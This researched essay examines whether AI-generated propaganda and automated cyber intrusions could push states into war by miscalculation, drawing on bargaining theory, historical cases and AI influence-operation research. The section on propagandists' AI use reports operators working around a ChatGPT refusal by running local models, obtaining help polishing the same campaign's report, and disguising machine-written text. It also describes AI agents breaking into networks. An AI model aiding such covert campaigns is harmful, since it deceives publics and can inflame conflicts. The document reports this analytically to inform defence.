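# Generative AI, Automated Cyber-Attacks and the Risk of War by Miscalculation

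## What war by miscalculation is, and how information and cyber operations could cause it

War by miscalculation is a war that at least one side would have avoided had it judged the other's intentions, strength or actions correctly. The First World War is the usual example, though historians still argue over whether it qualifies. Artificial intelligence has revived interest in the subject because software can now produce convincing false text, pictures and voices cheaply, and can break into computer networks with little human direction. Some researchers fear that this could help start or widen a war that no government set out to fight. False content might persuade a public, or its leaders, that force is necessary. An automated intrusion into a military network might look to its victim like the first stage of an attack.

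### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Both fears are based on a theory of escalation much older than the technology. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021), a study of AI and nuclear crises, uses a common definition, in which a conflict escalates when it grows in intensity or scope and crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. Some thresholds are firebreaks, which are lines between kinds of force that both sides think it important not to cross, such as the one between conventional and nuclear weapons. Other thresholds matter to one government but are not recognized by its opponent.

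Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses such a line because it expects to gain something. Germany did this in 1917, when it turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of defeating Britain quickly.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but doesn't know that it is crossing a line that matters to the other. In 1950 China sent its army into Korea after American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) recounts that Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, had seen no danger of Chinese intervention because he assumed Beijing understood that the troops posed no threat to it.

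Accidental escalation follows from an act that no leader ordered. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and the exchange helped cause the Blitz, Germany's bombing campaign against British cities.

Miscalculation can play a part in any of these. Germany's submarine decision was fully deliberate, but it rested on a bad estimate of how fast the United States would join the war.

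### Why a mistaken belief can lead to war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the puzzle of why wars happen. War destroys things that both sides value, so both governments would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in. An explanation of a war must therefore show why the two sides missed a bargain that both would have preferred, not just that a leader expected to profit from fighting.

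Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. War would cost each state 10, and each has an even chance of winning the whole prize. Fighting is therefore worth 40 to each, which is half of 100 minus the cost of 10. B would rather concede anything up to 60 than fight, so any split that gives A between 40 and 60 is better than war for both. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and its width, 20, equals the two sides' combined costs.

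Now suppose A wrongly believes that it would win 75 per cent of the time. A then expects war to be worth 65, so it demands at least that much. B still judges the odds correctly and offers 60 at most. No deal satisfies both states, so they fight, even though dividing the prize would have left both better off.

By the same arithmetic, agreement becomes impossible only if A puts its chances above 70 per cent. At 70 per cent it would demand 60, which B could just accept. If each side stood to lose 20 from fighting instead of 10, A would settle for 55 even with its inflated estimate and B would concede up to 70, so they could still agree despite the mistake. An error large enough to cause a border war with small losses may therefore be too small to cause a ruinous war.

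Propaganda that stirs anger can make the prize seem more valuable. In Fearon's model the cost of war is relative to the value of winning, so this has the same effect as lowering the cost of war. If it cut each side's cost to the equivalent of 2, the range would shrink to between 48 and 52, and an overestimate of little more than 4 percentage points would close it. Anger alone does not close the range as long as war still has some cost.

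States can also agree about the odds of winning but misjudge each other's willingness to fight. If the odds are still even and the stake is worth 100, war is worth 50 to B minus what fighting would cost it. A thinks that cost is 30, so it expects B to give up as much as 80 to avoid war, and it confidently seizes 75. But B's real cost is only 10. B fights because war is worth 40 to it, more than the 25 it has left.

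Fearon argues that the two governments do not simply tell each other the truth because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If A grabbed less whenever B made a fierce announcement, B would make one whatever it intended, and A would learn nothing from it. A signal is credible only if sending it would hurt a bluffer. Mobilising troops can be such a signal, as can a public threat that would lose a leader support at home if he backed down (an audience cost). These signals work partly because they create a real danger of war, so they can raise the risk they are meant to reduce.

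Fearon finds both kinds of error in the historical record. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew better how far its army had improved, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about it. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German government had already discounted such talk. Three days earlier, its secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

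AI may make relative strength harder to judge. Analysts can count ships, tanks and warheads, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out, but they have no comparable way to estimate how a rival's AI would perform in battle. The more private information each side has about its own strength, the easier it is for both to expect to win.

The bargaining argument assumes that the disputants can divide the prize, or compensate each other for it, and that leaders do not enjoy gambling. War can also start without a mistake. A declining state may attack a rising one because it cannot trust its rival to honour today's bargain once the balance of power has shifted, and Fearon treats this commitment problem as a separate cause of war. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so explaining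 why a particular crisis ended in fighting is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A false AI-generated video or a misread intrusion could therefore raise the chance of war without anyone being able to prove afterwards that it caused one.

### Errors in both directions

Fearon assumes that leaders are rational and misjudge only because they lack information. Jervis also allows for ordinary human bias, and describes two opposite mistakes that can lead to war. In the first, an aggressor underestimates other states' willingness to resist, a pattern he associates with the Second World War. In the second, two states that could settle their differences each exaggerate the other's hostility and arm against it, which confirms the other's fears. This is the spiral model, usually associated with 1914. The remedies conflict, because the firmness that deters an aggressor also frightens a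 state that was acting only out of fear.

Jervis thinks governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful assume that everyone else knows it too, so they read another state's defensive reaction as aggression. Threatening acts are also more vivid than friendly ones. The Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War, for instance, made little impression in the West. An official who discovers a foreign intruder in a military network would presumably start with the same bias towards suspicion.

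Yet Jervis is wary of blaming misperception for war, and his reasons also apply to claims about AI. Leaders misjudged many things before both world wars, but those errors did not necessarily cause the wars. He argues that Britain and France would have fought sooner if they had understood Hitler. The threats that Japan and the United States exchanged in 1941 mostly revealed an existing conflict over China. He thinks Germany would probably have gone to war in 1914 even if it had known that it would face Russia, France and Britain together, but that leaders might well have held back if they had foreseen four years of slaughter. Scholars also study wars more than they study peaceful relationships, so nobody knows how often governments misread each other and stay at peace.

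Another objection is that leaders do not stumble into wars at all. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023) cite the historian Marc Trachtenberg's argument that the German chancellor never lost control of events in 1914, but gave up trying to prevent the war after weeks of strain. They add that even after an accident, somebody still has to choose a response. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) makes a similar point using past cases of restraint. American leaders did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel in April 2024 did not set off a full-scale war. The United States and Israel did go to war with Iran in 2026, but they did so deliberately, nearly two years after that attack.

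This is a strong argument against the idea that war can escape leaders' control. It is a much weaker argument against the idea of war by miscalculation, because a leader who orders an attack based on a false belief has still made a choice. The argument shifts attention to what leaders believe when they decide, how sure they are, and how long they have to check.

### Posen's three causes, and what AI might add

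In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, the political scientist Barry Posen (1982) warned that the pressures of a large conventional war between nuclear powers could push leaders into decisions they had never wanted to make. He feared that NATO, while fighting a conventional war, might destroy Soviet air-defence radars and hunt Soviet missile submarines, and that Moscow could mistake these operations for preparation for a nuclear first strike. *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) developed this into a general account in which the danger arises from normal military operations, without any accident or any wish to use nuclear weapons. Johnson draws three causes from that account and asks how AI would affect each.

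The first risk is the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes to protect itself often make others less secure. Outsiders can rarely tell a defensive measure from an offensive one. AI could worsen this dilemma by helping conventional forces find mobile missile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines. One government may regard this as better surveillance, while its rival may fear losing the weapons its survival depends on. Reliance on digital systems adds to the danger because if a military cannot fight without its networks, its enemy has a reason to attack them early, which gives the military a reason to strike first.

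Posen's next cause is the fog of war, the confusion that surrounds any crisis or battle. Johnson argues that disinformation could add to it. During a stand-off between nuclear rivals, someone could spread false reports of a nuclear detonation, of troop movements or of missiles leaving their bases. A third party might even do this to make the two rivals fight, and the result would be a catalytic war. Leaders with too much information and too little time fall back on mental shortcuts, and some may treat social media as a fair measure of public opinion. In 2018, a mistaken alert told people in Hawaii that a missile was on its way, which showed on a small scale the panic a false warning can cause.

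The remaining cause is offensive doctrine, meaning military plans that favor striking early and deep. Several nuclear powers control their conventional and nuclear forces through the same command systems. A cyber-attack meant to weaken a conventional campaign could therefore look like an attempt to disable the nuclear arsenal, and a government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons has a motive to use them first.

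Johnson describes plausible mechanisms but acknowledges that the effect of these information techniques in a nuclear crisis is untested. He also notes that AI could reduce the risk, for example by improving early-warning systems so that they raise fewer false alarms. His main real-world example is the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, when false stories and doctored images circulated after a terrorist attack in Kashmir, during a heated Indian election. In the journal article, he links this material to calls for retaliation. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute, he goes further and presents disinformation, deception and misperception as the cause of the near-conflict. That claim is hard to support with the evidence he offers. The terrorist attack was real and gave India a reason to respond regardless of what people saw online, and neither version separates the effect of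 the attack from that of the false material.

### Two routes from a computer to a war

An information operation is an organised effort, open or covert, to change what a chosen audience believes or does. Governments ran such operations long before computers existed. They can now use generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, choosing its own actions.

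A cyber operation is any intrusion into or disruption of another party's computers. Cyber espionage copies data and leaves the system running. A cyber-attack damages or disables something, as the Stuxnet malware did when it disrupted Iran's nuclear programme. Governments expect to be spied on but may respond very differently to sabotage.

With these terms, the propaganda route runs as follows:

1. Someone fabricates content, such as a video of an atrocity, and puts it in front of an audience.
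2. The public, or a leader, believes it.
3. The belief creates pressure to act, because voters demand a response or because waiting now seems dangerous.
4. The government uses force.

The cyber route has a different sequence:

1. An AI agent or other automated tool breaks into another state's network.
2. The defenders detect the intrusion.
3. They misread it, for instance by taking espionage for preparation for an attack or by blaming the wrong country.
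4. Their government retaliates.

Each link needs its own evidence. An experiment can show that readers find AI-written propaganda persuasive without showing whether they would then press their government to fight. Similarly, a test in which an AI agent breaks into a network doesn't show how the victim would interpret the break-in. The full chain is also less likely to occur than any single link. If, for illustration, each of the three transitions in either route happened half the time, only one attempt in eight would end in force.

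Automation complicates that reassurance because it can multiply the number of attempts, which makes a rare outcome more likely to occur at least once. But the attempts are not independent, since audiences can grow sceptical and defenders can learn what a routine intrusion looks like. The final link, from pressure or misreading to the use of force, is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that the government would have held back had it known the truth, which is the test Jervis applied to the world wars.

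## How propaganda has built public support for war

For propaganda to lead to war, public feeling must have some influence on what leaders do. Political scientists were studying this influence, mostly in the United States, long before generative AI existed.

Some of the most direct evidence that public opinion affects decisions to use force comes from an experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) presented them with a hypothetical crisis and randomly varied what they were told about public opinion. Parliamentarians were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they expected serious political damage if they went against the public. Tomz and her colleagues also asked citizens in Israel and the United States to judge parties or candidates whose features varied at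 random. Security policy affected these judgements as much as economic or religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. Politicians therefore have some reason to fear that voters will punish a weak response to an outrage.

### Rallies, elite cues and audience costs

The rally effect is a short, sharp rise in a leader's popularity during an international crisis. The political scientist John Mueller made the idea well known in the early 1970s. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reports that Jimmy Carter's approval rose 26 points after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, and George W. Bush's rose 39 points after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *How Trump's Approval Stacks Up Against Modern Wartime Presidents* (RealClearPolling, 2026) reports that George H. W. Bush's approval rose from 64 to 82 per cent within about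 a week in January 1991, as the bombing of Iraq began. A leader who expects such a rise has a motive to fight, or to exaggerate an incident.

Rallies on this scale are rare. Across 41 US foreign-policy crises between 1950 and 1985, presidential approval rose by an average of only 1.4 points. *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi, 2022) examined 46 militarised disputes using 34,118 survey responses from 27 countries, and found that the disputes made leaders less popular on average.

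Americans did not rally behind the war when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Ramsay and Gallagher reviewed the American polls from its first two months. Fox News initially found the country evenly split, but most other early polls put support at little more than 40 per cent, and by 20 April YouGov measured it at 31 per cent. A week into the war, 59 per cent of registered voters told Quinnipiac that Iran had not posed an imminent military threat, and 62 per cent said the administration had not clearly explained its reasons. Donald Trump's approval slipped from 41 per cent just before the attack to 39 per cent in early April. The case shows that a government can start a war without first winning over its public.

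One explanation for why people support some wars and not others is that they follow politicians they trust, a process known as elite cueing. Berinsky (2007), in *Assuming the Costs of War*, compared American opinion during the Second World War and the Iraq War and found little sign that citizens weighed the costs of fighting against the benefits. The public divided when political leaders did, and gave them wide latitude to wage war when they agreed. If that is right, a false story does far more to build support for war once leading politicians repeat it.

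The theory has exceptions. Many Democrats opposed invading Iraq in 2003, although few prominent American politicians spoke against it. Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino suggest, according to the political science site Good Authority, that these voters were responding to foreign leaders whose objections the American media had covered widely. In 2026 leading Democrats said little about Iran beyond demanding a vote in Congress, yet about four in five Democratic voters opposed the war. Perhaps their existing opinion of Trump was the only cue they needed.

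Audience costs make it harder for a leader to back down from a public threat. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, cites experimental evidence from Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf that the public punishes a leader more for retreating from an explicit threat than from an ambiguous one. A false report that provokes an explicit threat could therefore constrain a leader even after it is disproved. However, the leader could also justify backing down by saying that he now has better information.

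### When settling costs a leader more than fighting

The bargaining example shows how much domestic anger would make war unavoidable. In that example, war was worth 40 to each state after subtracting the 10 it would lose by fighting, so both would accept any split of the 100 that gave A between 40 and 60.

Suppose that propaganda has persuaded each public that the other side murders children, and that voters will punish any leader who makes a deal with murderers. War would give each country 40, and the punishment takes 15 from whatever a leader gains by settling, so each leader needs a share of at least 55 to do as well as by fighting. Together they need 110, but there is only 100 to divide. They fight, although both have judged the military odds correctly and an even split would have given each country 50 instead of 40.

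*Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) models this gap between leaders and citizens. In the model, the citizen values only the settlement itself, while the leader also counts the political damage it does him. Leaders may also feel less of a war's losses than the people who fight it. If each leader in the example felt only half of those losses, war would be worth 45 to him and the bargaining range would shrink to 45–55, even before anyone punished him for compromising.

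If leaders feel the full cost of the war, the bargaining range closes only when the two domestic penalties add up to more than 20, the war's combined cost. A penalty of 15 in country A alone would leave a narrow space for agreement, because A's leader would need 55 and B could still concede 60. Propaganda aimed at only one public would therefore have to create a penalty above 20 in that country, while propaganda that inflamed both could close the range with a smaller penalty in each.

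A penalty for settling can leave no deal that both sides prefer to war, whereas anger that only makes the prize seem more valuable does not. Fearon suspected that similar pressures explain disputes that look impossible to divide. He argued that most international issues allow some compromise or compensation in principle, and that where they do not, the obstacle often comes from domestic politics.

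The public may also punish a leader for going to war. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that earlier experiments had shown that audience costs exist but had not compared them with the political damage from fighting. They therefore ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. The comparison matters because if each leader also lost 15 at home by going to war, war would be worth only 25 to him, he would again accept any share of 40 or more, and the original range would reappear. The polling on Iran gives reason to doubt that voters are always harder on a leader who compromises.

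Leaders can also hide a concession so that the public cannot punish them for it. John F. Kennedy helped to end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 by promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, on condition that the Soviet government kept the promise secret.

### Experiments with Russian propaganda

The best experimental evidence that a government can create public support for war comes from Russia. *Pre-war experimental evidence that Putin's propaganda elicited strong support for military invasion* (Krishnarajan and Tolstrup, 2023) reports a survey of 4,144 Russians conducted in February and March 2021, about a year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The survey measured opinion before the heaviest wartime propaganda began and before repression made honest answers more dangerous.

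Each respondent read a short invented news item about either Georgia or Latvia. In the control version, the country had redesigned its passport to look less Russian. Other respondents read about a cultural threat, in which the country banned Russian children from learning Russian in primary school and its leadership called Russians "uncultured". The rest read about a security threat, in which the country funded long-range missiles near the Russian border and called Russians "weak". Some of the threatening items also included a statement from Vladimir Putin, who either played the matter down or called it a direct threat that Russia must counter. All respondents then said whether they would favour using Russian military force against the country to stop what it was doing.

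| What respondents read | All respondents in favour of force | Putin's supporters in favour of force |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural threat | 13% | 16% |
| Cultural threat and escalating statement | 22% | 28% |
| Security threat | 40% | about 50% |
| Security threat and escalating statement | 48% | 59% |

Only about 8 per cent of those who read the passport story favoured force. The rise from 8 to 48 per cent is large compared with most experiments on support for war, which shift opinion by 7 to 14 percentage points. Only 15 per cent of Putin's supporters still opposed force after reading about the missiles and his warning.

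Most of that rise, 32 of the 40 points, came from the reported missiles, and Putin's words added the other 8. The experiment presented the invented event as fact, with no rival account and no reason to doubt it, so the result measures how people react to a threat they think is real. It does not measure how many would have believed the story if they had seen it on television or social media. The researchers consider the set-up realistic for Russia, where state-controlled television is the main news source for about 65 per cent of people, but it would be much less realistic in a country with competing news media.

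Two other results are worrying. Respondents were as ready to attack Latvia as Georgia, although attacking Latvia, a NATO member, could bring Russia into war with the whole alliance. And Putin's calming statement barely lowered support, even among his own followers. In the bargaining example, a leader may therefore find it easier to create a domestic penalty for compromise than to remove it. Krishnarajan and Tolstrup caution that one mild sentence is a limited test of how well a president can persuade, and that some respondents may have read his calm as contempt for a weak enemy.

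Krishnarajan and Tolstrup conclude that control of public opinion made invading Ukraine feasible for Putin, and perhaps attractive. They do not claim that it forced him to invade, and the Russian public did not push him into the war.

Russian claims can also reduce foreign support for Ukraine, an effect that the usual warnings about propaganda and war overlook. *The causes and consequences of public misperceptions* (Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian, 2026) reports survey experiments run in the United States on 24 February 2022, the day the invasion began, and again in February 2024. The experiments randomly varied whether Americans saw false Russian justifications for the war and whether they saw fact-checks from American political figures. Some of the false claims could reduce support for sanctions on Russia and military aid to Ukraine, and emotionally powerful claims were particularly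 likely to do so, while others had no such effect. Foreign propaganda of this type makes its audience less willing to resist an aggressor, rather than more willing to start a fight. That could still contribute to a war, because an aggressor who expects little resistance has more reason to attack.

Fact-checking can correct beliefs without changing loyalties. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* (2024) describes experiments in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine in late 2022. Fact-checks reduced belief in pro-Kremlin falsehoods overall, mainly because of their effect in Russia and Ukraine, but did not change which side people supported. Most people in those countries had already chosen a side by then. A correction might do more in the first days of a crisis, when opinions are less settled.

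### The *Maine*, Tonkin, Nayirah and Iraq

Warnings about AI propaganda often draw on American history, and four episodes come up repeatedly.

The oldest example is the explosion that destroyed the American battleship *Maine* in Havana harbour on 15 February 1898 and killed more than 260 men. Cubans had been fighting for independence from Spain since 1895. *The Life Cycle of American War Propaganda* (Burke, 2026), a student magazine article, repeats the popular account that exaggerated "yellow journalism" had already won Americans over to the Cuban cause. William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* blamed Spain for the explosion before anyone had investigated it. A US naval inquiry then concluded that a mine had sunk the ship, but did not say who had laid it. Admiral Hyman Rickover reopened the question in 1976 and concluded that the explosion had probably started inside the ship, perhaps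 because of a coal fire. Experts still disagree about the cause, but nobody has produced good evidence that the Spanish government was responsible.

Much of the public and many members of Congress held Spain responsible anyway. President William McKinley had not yet decided to fight, and he spent most of the next eight weeks negotiating before he asked Congress for authority to intervene. That makes the *Maine* the best American example of public anger putting pressure on a reluctant leader. Even so, many historians think the newspapers' influence has been exaggerated. W. Joseph Campbell, who has studied the yellow press, argues that it did not cause the war. Spain refused to give up Cuba, and the rebels would accept only independence. The newspapers exaggerated the suffering in Cuba, but it was real. Spanish commanders had forced rural Cubans into guarded towns where, by most modern estimates,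 more than 100,000 died.

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats fired on the US destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack, which never happened. The crews had misread their radar and sonar in darkness and bad weather, and within hours the commander on the scene sent a message that cast doubt on the report. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that same day. Congress soon authorised him to use force in South-East Asia, with no votes against in the House and two in the Senate. Administration officials had concealed from most legislators how far the United States was involved in South Vietnamese raids on the North's coast, which made the first attack look unprovoked.

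Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, later found that its analysts had misread intercepted messages and then left out most of the evidence that contradicted their reading. He thought they were covering up an honest mistake. Johnson seems to have believed the report at first and doubted it soon afterwards. But his aides had drafted a congressional resolution months earlier, and the armed forces already had a list of targets. The false report probably brought forward the first air strikes and made the resolution easier to pass. Johnson began sustained bombing and sent combat units only in 1965, after further decisions that did not depend on that night's events.

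In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old Kuwaiti girl named Nayirah spoke to a group of US members of Congress and said she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of hospital incubators and leave them to die. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story, and Amnesty International reported that more than 300 babies had died this way, a claim it withdrew after the war. In 1992 the journalist John MacArthur revealed that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton had helped arrange her appearance for a group that the Kuwaiti government funded.

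The Senate authorised war in January 1991 by 52 votes to 47, and several senators had mentioned the incubator story. Three changed votes would have defeated the resolution, so the story could conceivably have made the difference. It is much harder to argue that the story changed Bush's mind. He had said within days of the invasion that it would not stand, he had sent several hundred thousand troops to the region before the vote, and he later said that he had not needed Congress's permission.

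In 2002 and early 2003 the American and British governments claimed that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Intelligence agencies in several countries and most Americans had believed that Iraq had at least some of these weapons. Saddam Hussein had encouraged this belief, partly to deter Iran. But a US Senate committee later found that the main American intelligence assessment had overstated the evidence, and that officials' public claims went beyond even that assessment, especially when they linked Iraq to al-Qaeda.

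Historians still disagree about when George W. Bush decided to invade Iraq. According to the minutes of a British government meeting in July 2002, the head of British foreign intelligence had returned from Washington with the impression that officials there now saw war as inevitable. The historian Melvyn Leffler argues that Bush was still undecided then, and that fear of another attack after September 2001 drove him more than any settled wish to invade. Whenever he decided, claims about Iraq's weapons helped win support in Congress and among the public. Maxey (2025), in *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force*, finds that the early surge of support for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and of deference to the president, was short-lived but allowed institutional changes that proved hard to reverse.

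### How well the precedents fit AI

None of these four cases is a good example of a foreign enemy fabricating an atrocity to trick a public into demanding war, though people who cite them as a warning about deepfakes usually have that threat in mind. American newspapers and an American naval inquiry blamed a mine for the loss of the *Maine*. The Tonkin report came from American ships and intelligence. The public's own government assembled and presented the case about Iraqi weapons, though it drew on some foreign material, including forged documents about uranium from Niger. Only Nayirah's testimony began as a foreign government's influence campaign, and that government was a friendly one whose country Iraq really had occupied.

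A president, a naval court or a respected human rights organisation also vouched for each of the four stories, and elite cues matter a great deal if Berinsky is right. An anonymous video planted by a hostile intelligence service would lack such backing at first, and would probably have to fool a politician or a major news outlet to get it. These cases are therefore fairly good evidence that a government can win support for a war with false claims, but weak evidence that an outsider can push a country into one.

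The list is also biased, because it contains only episodes that preceded wars. In December 1937 Japanese aircraft sank the American gunboat *Panay* on the Yangtze River in China, and newsreel cameramen on board filmed the attack. The American government accepted an apology and compensation, and President Franklin Roosevelt asked for the most damning footage to be cut before the film reached cinemas. Neither the government nor most of the public wanted a war with Japan, and authentic footage of an attack on an American ship did not change that.

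Defenders of the analogy reasonably reply that domestic leaders can use AI too. When Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council in February 2003, he had to use drawings of the supposed mobile weapons laboratories because no photographs existed. A government in the same position today could produce a convincing video, tailor its message to different groups of voters, or flood social media with what looked like spontaneous public anger. The historical cases and the Russian experiment are both directly relevant to this kind of threat.

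But those cases suggest that a lack of convincing material seldom held governments back. A teenager's testimony and a mistaken naval report were persuasive enough at the time, and Krishnarajan and Tolstrup produced their effect with a few sentences of text. AI would change little unless it made official deception more persuasive or harder to expose. Experiments with AI-written propaganda can test its persuasiveness. Exposure may depend more on journalists, opposition politicians and leaks than on the quality of the fake, and a government that controls the news already has less to fear from any of them.

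### Wars sold by deception and wars entered by mistake

A leader who lies to get public support for a war he already wants enters it deliberately. His public misjudges the enemy because of his propaganda, but he does not share that mistake, though he may have misjudged the enemy in other ways. Jervis asked whether leaders in the world wars would have held back if they had known the truth, and the same question can be used to distinguish a war of miscalculation from a deliberate one.

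By that test, the American air strikes of August 1964 were probably a mistake, at least in their timing, because Johnson had not retaliated for the earlier, real attack. The Gulf War was not, since George H. W. Bush would almost certainly have fought without the incubator story. The answer for the 2003 invasion of Iraq depends on whether fear of the weapons was George W. Bush's real reason for invading or mainly his best argument for it.

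Legislatures complicate the test because they share in the decision. Senator William Fulbright, who steered the Tonkin resolution through the Senate, later regretted his part in it and said that the administration had misled him. If enough legislators would have voted differently had they known the facts, and if the president would have respected the result, then the country entered the war by mistake, even though the president wanted it. The bargaining example is similarly ambiguous. The two leaders whose angry voters kept them from settling fully understood their situation, but if the atrocities that enraged those voters never happened, the war still resulted from a false belief about the other side.

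Deception and error can also occur in the same war. In 2022 Russian state media told the public that Ukraine was committing genocide against Russian speakers, while the Kremlin appears to have mistakenly expected a quick and easy victory. Even a perfect fact-check of the genocide claim would not have corrected the Kremlin's estimate of how hard Ukraine would fight.

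## What generative AI adds to propaganda

Governments won support for wars long before AI existed, so generative AI matters here only if it lets propagandists do something new, or do the old things far more often. Warnings about AI propaganda tend to combine four claims: that AI makes propaganda cheaper, increases its volume, makes each message more persuasive, and allows a personal conversation with every member of an audience. The evidence for greater volume is fairly good, but the evidence on cost is mostly indirect. AI-written articles are about as persuasive as articles by human propagandists, but not clearly more so. The main new capability is personal conversation, which persuades people very well when researchers pay them to discuss a chosen topic, but much less well when they use a chatbot for their own purposes.

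### How propagandists use AI at each step

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which bans accounts it links to covert campaigns and then reports what they did. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) covers several campaigns, including some with ties to Russia and China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another, which the company exposed in August. These reports cover only operators who used OpenAI's models and were caught, so they probably miss the more careful ones.

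In October 2025 a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help discrediting the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. The draft plan played on Japanese worries about immigration, living costs and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the operators had apparently gone ahead without it. Their organisation also ran Chinese AI models on its own computers, where no American company could switch them off.

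The most obvious use of generative AI in propaganda is writing. One user, probably in Russia, generated long articles on African politics. Many of them appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. The user sometimes asked for text without em-dashes so that it would look less machine-written.

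AI may help foreign propagandists most with translation, because clumsy language has often given their campaigns away. The Russian operators whom OpenAI exposed in August 2026 wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any sign of that in the English posts. They were promoting a fake research institute whose website, written without ChatGPT, contained the kind of mistake they were trying to avoid. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

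The operators in these cases mostly used AI-generated pictures and video as decoration, in logos for Telegram channels, banners for Facebook pages and promotional clips, rather than as false evidence of an event. Fake war footage made with the same tools has also circulated in recent conflicts.

Someone then has to run the accounts. The operators described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. This saves work, but platforms can still delete fake accounts, and the anti-Takaichi team reported losing almost 200 in the first few days. The wider Chinese effort still seems to have needed at least hundreds of staff.

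AI can also write replies. The fake institute answered real users on the publishing platform Substack and invited them to follow its channel. Another campaign, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, generated comments from supposed members of the public and posted most of them under its own articles to create the appearance of a debate.

The last step is to measure the results. Operators asked ChatGPT to summarise their channels' activity and to tidy up reports for their managers. In such reports, a team can count its posts more easily than it can show whether they changed anybody's mind. The most popular video on one YouTube channel from the campaign against Takaichi had four views when OpenAI checked.

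Generative AI does not give a propagandist an audience. A user with ties to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin network with about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel, once generated seven posts from a single prompt. Six of them appeared on X from different accounts. The most successful got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 from an account with 827. The difference in followers explains the gap in views better than the wording does.

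AI has made text almost free, but that only partly reduces the cost of an ambitious campaign, because text was never the main expense. The Rybar-linked user edited or translated proposals that included local agents, large events and paid articles in the French-language press. The most expensive project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year.

### AI-written articles

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test comparing AI propaganda with real propaganda. They took six English-language articles from covert campaigns that originated in Iran or Russia and had GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, write new articles on the same topics. For each original article, they gave the model a sentence or two stating the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate.

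In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each respondent read articles on two of the six topics and said whether they agreed with the main claims. Their opinions on the other four topics, which they had not read about, provided the comparison.

| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unselected | 43.5% |
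| GPT-3 articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from prompts in better English | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Best GPT-3 article on each topic, from prompts in better English | 52.7% |

Even an unselected GPT-3 article raised agreement by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for the original propaganda. With a little human help, the difference was not statistically significant. The figure in the last row somewhat overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness, because the researchers used readers' responses to identify the best articles. A propagandist would have to test several versions first or guess which was best.

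Current models write far better than GPT-3, and Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to be at least as persuasive. However, the human propaganda was easy to match. Only 38.7 per cent of readers thought it trustworthy, and it contained spelling and grammatical mistakes. It still changed minds, which suggests that readers who know little about a subject will accept a claim from a source they do not particularly trust.

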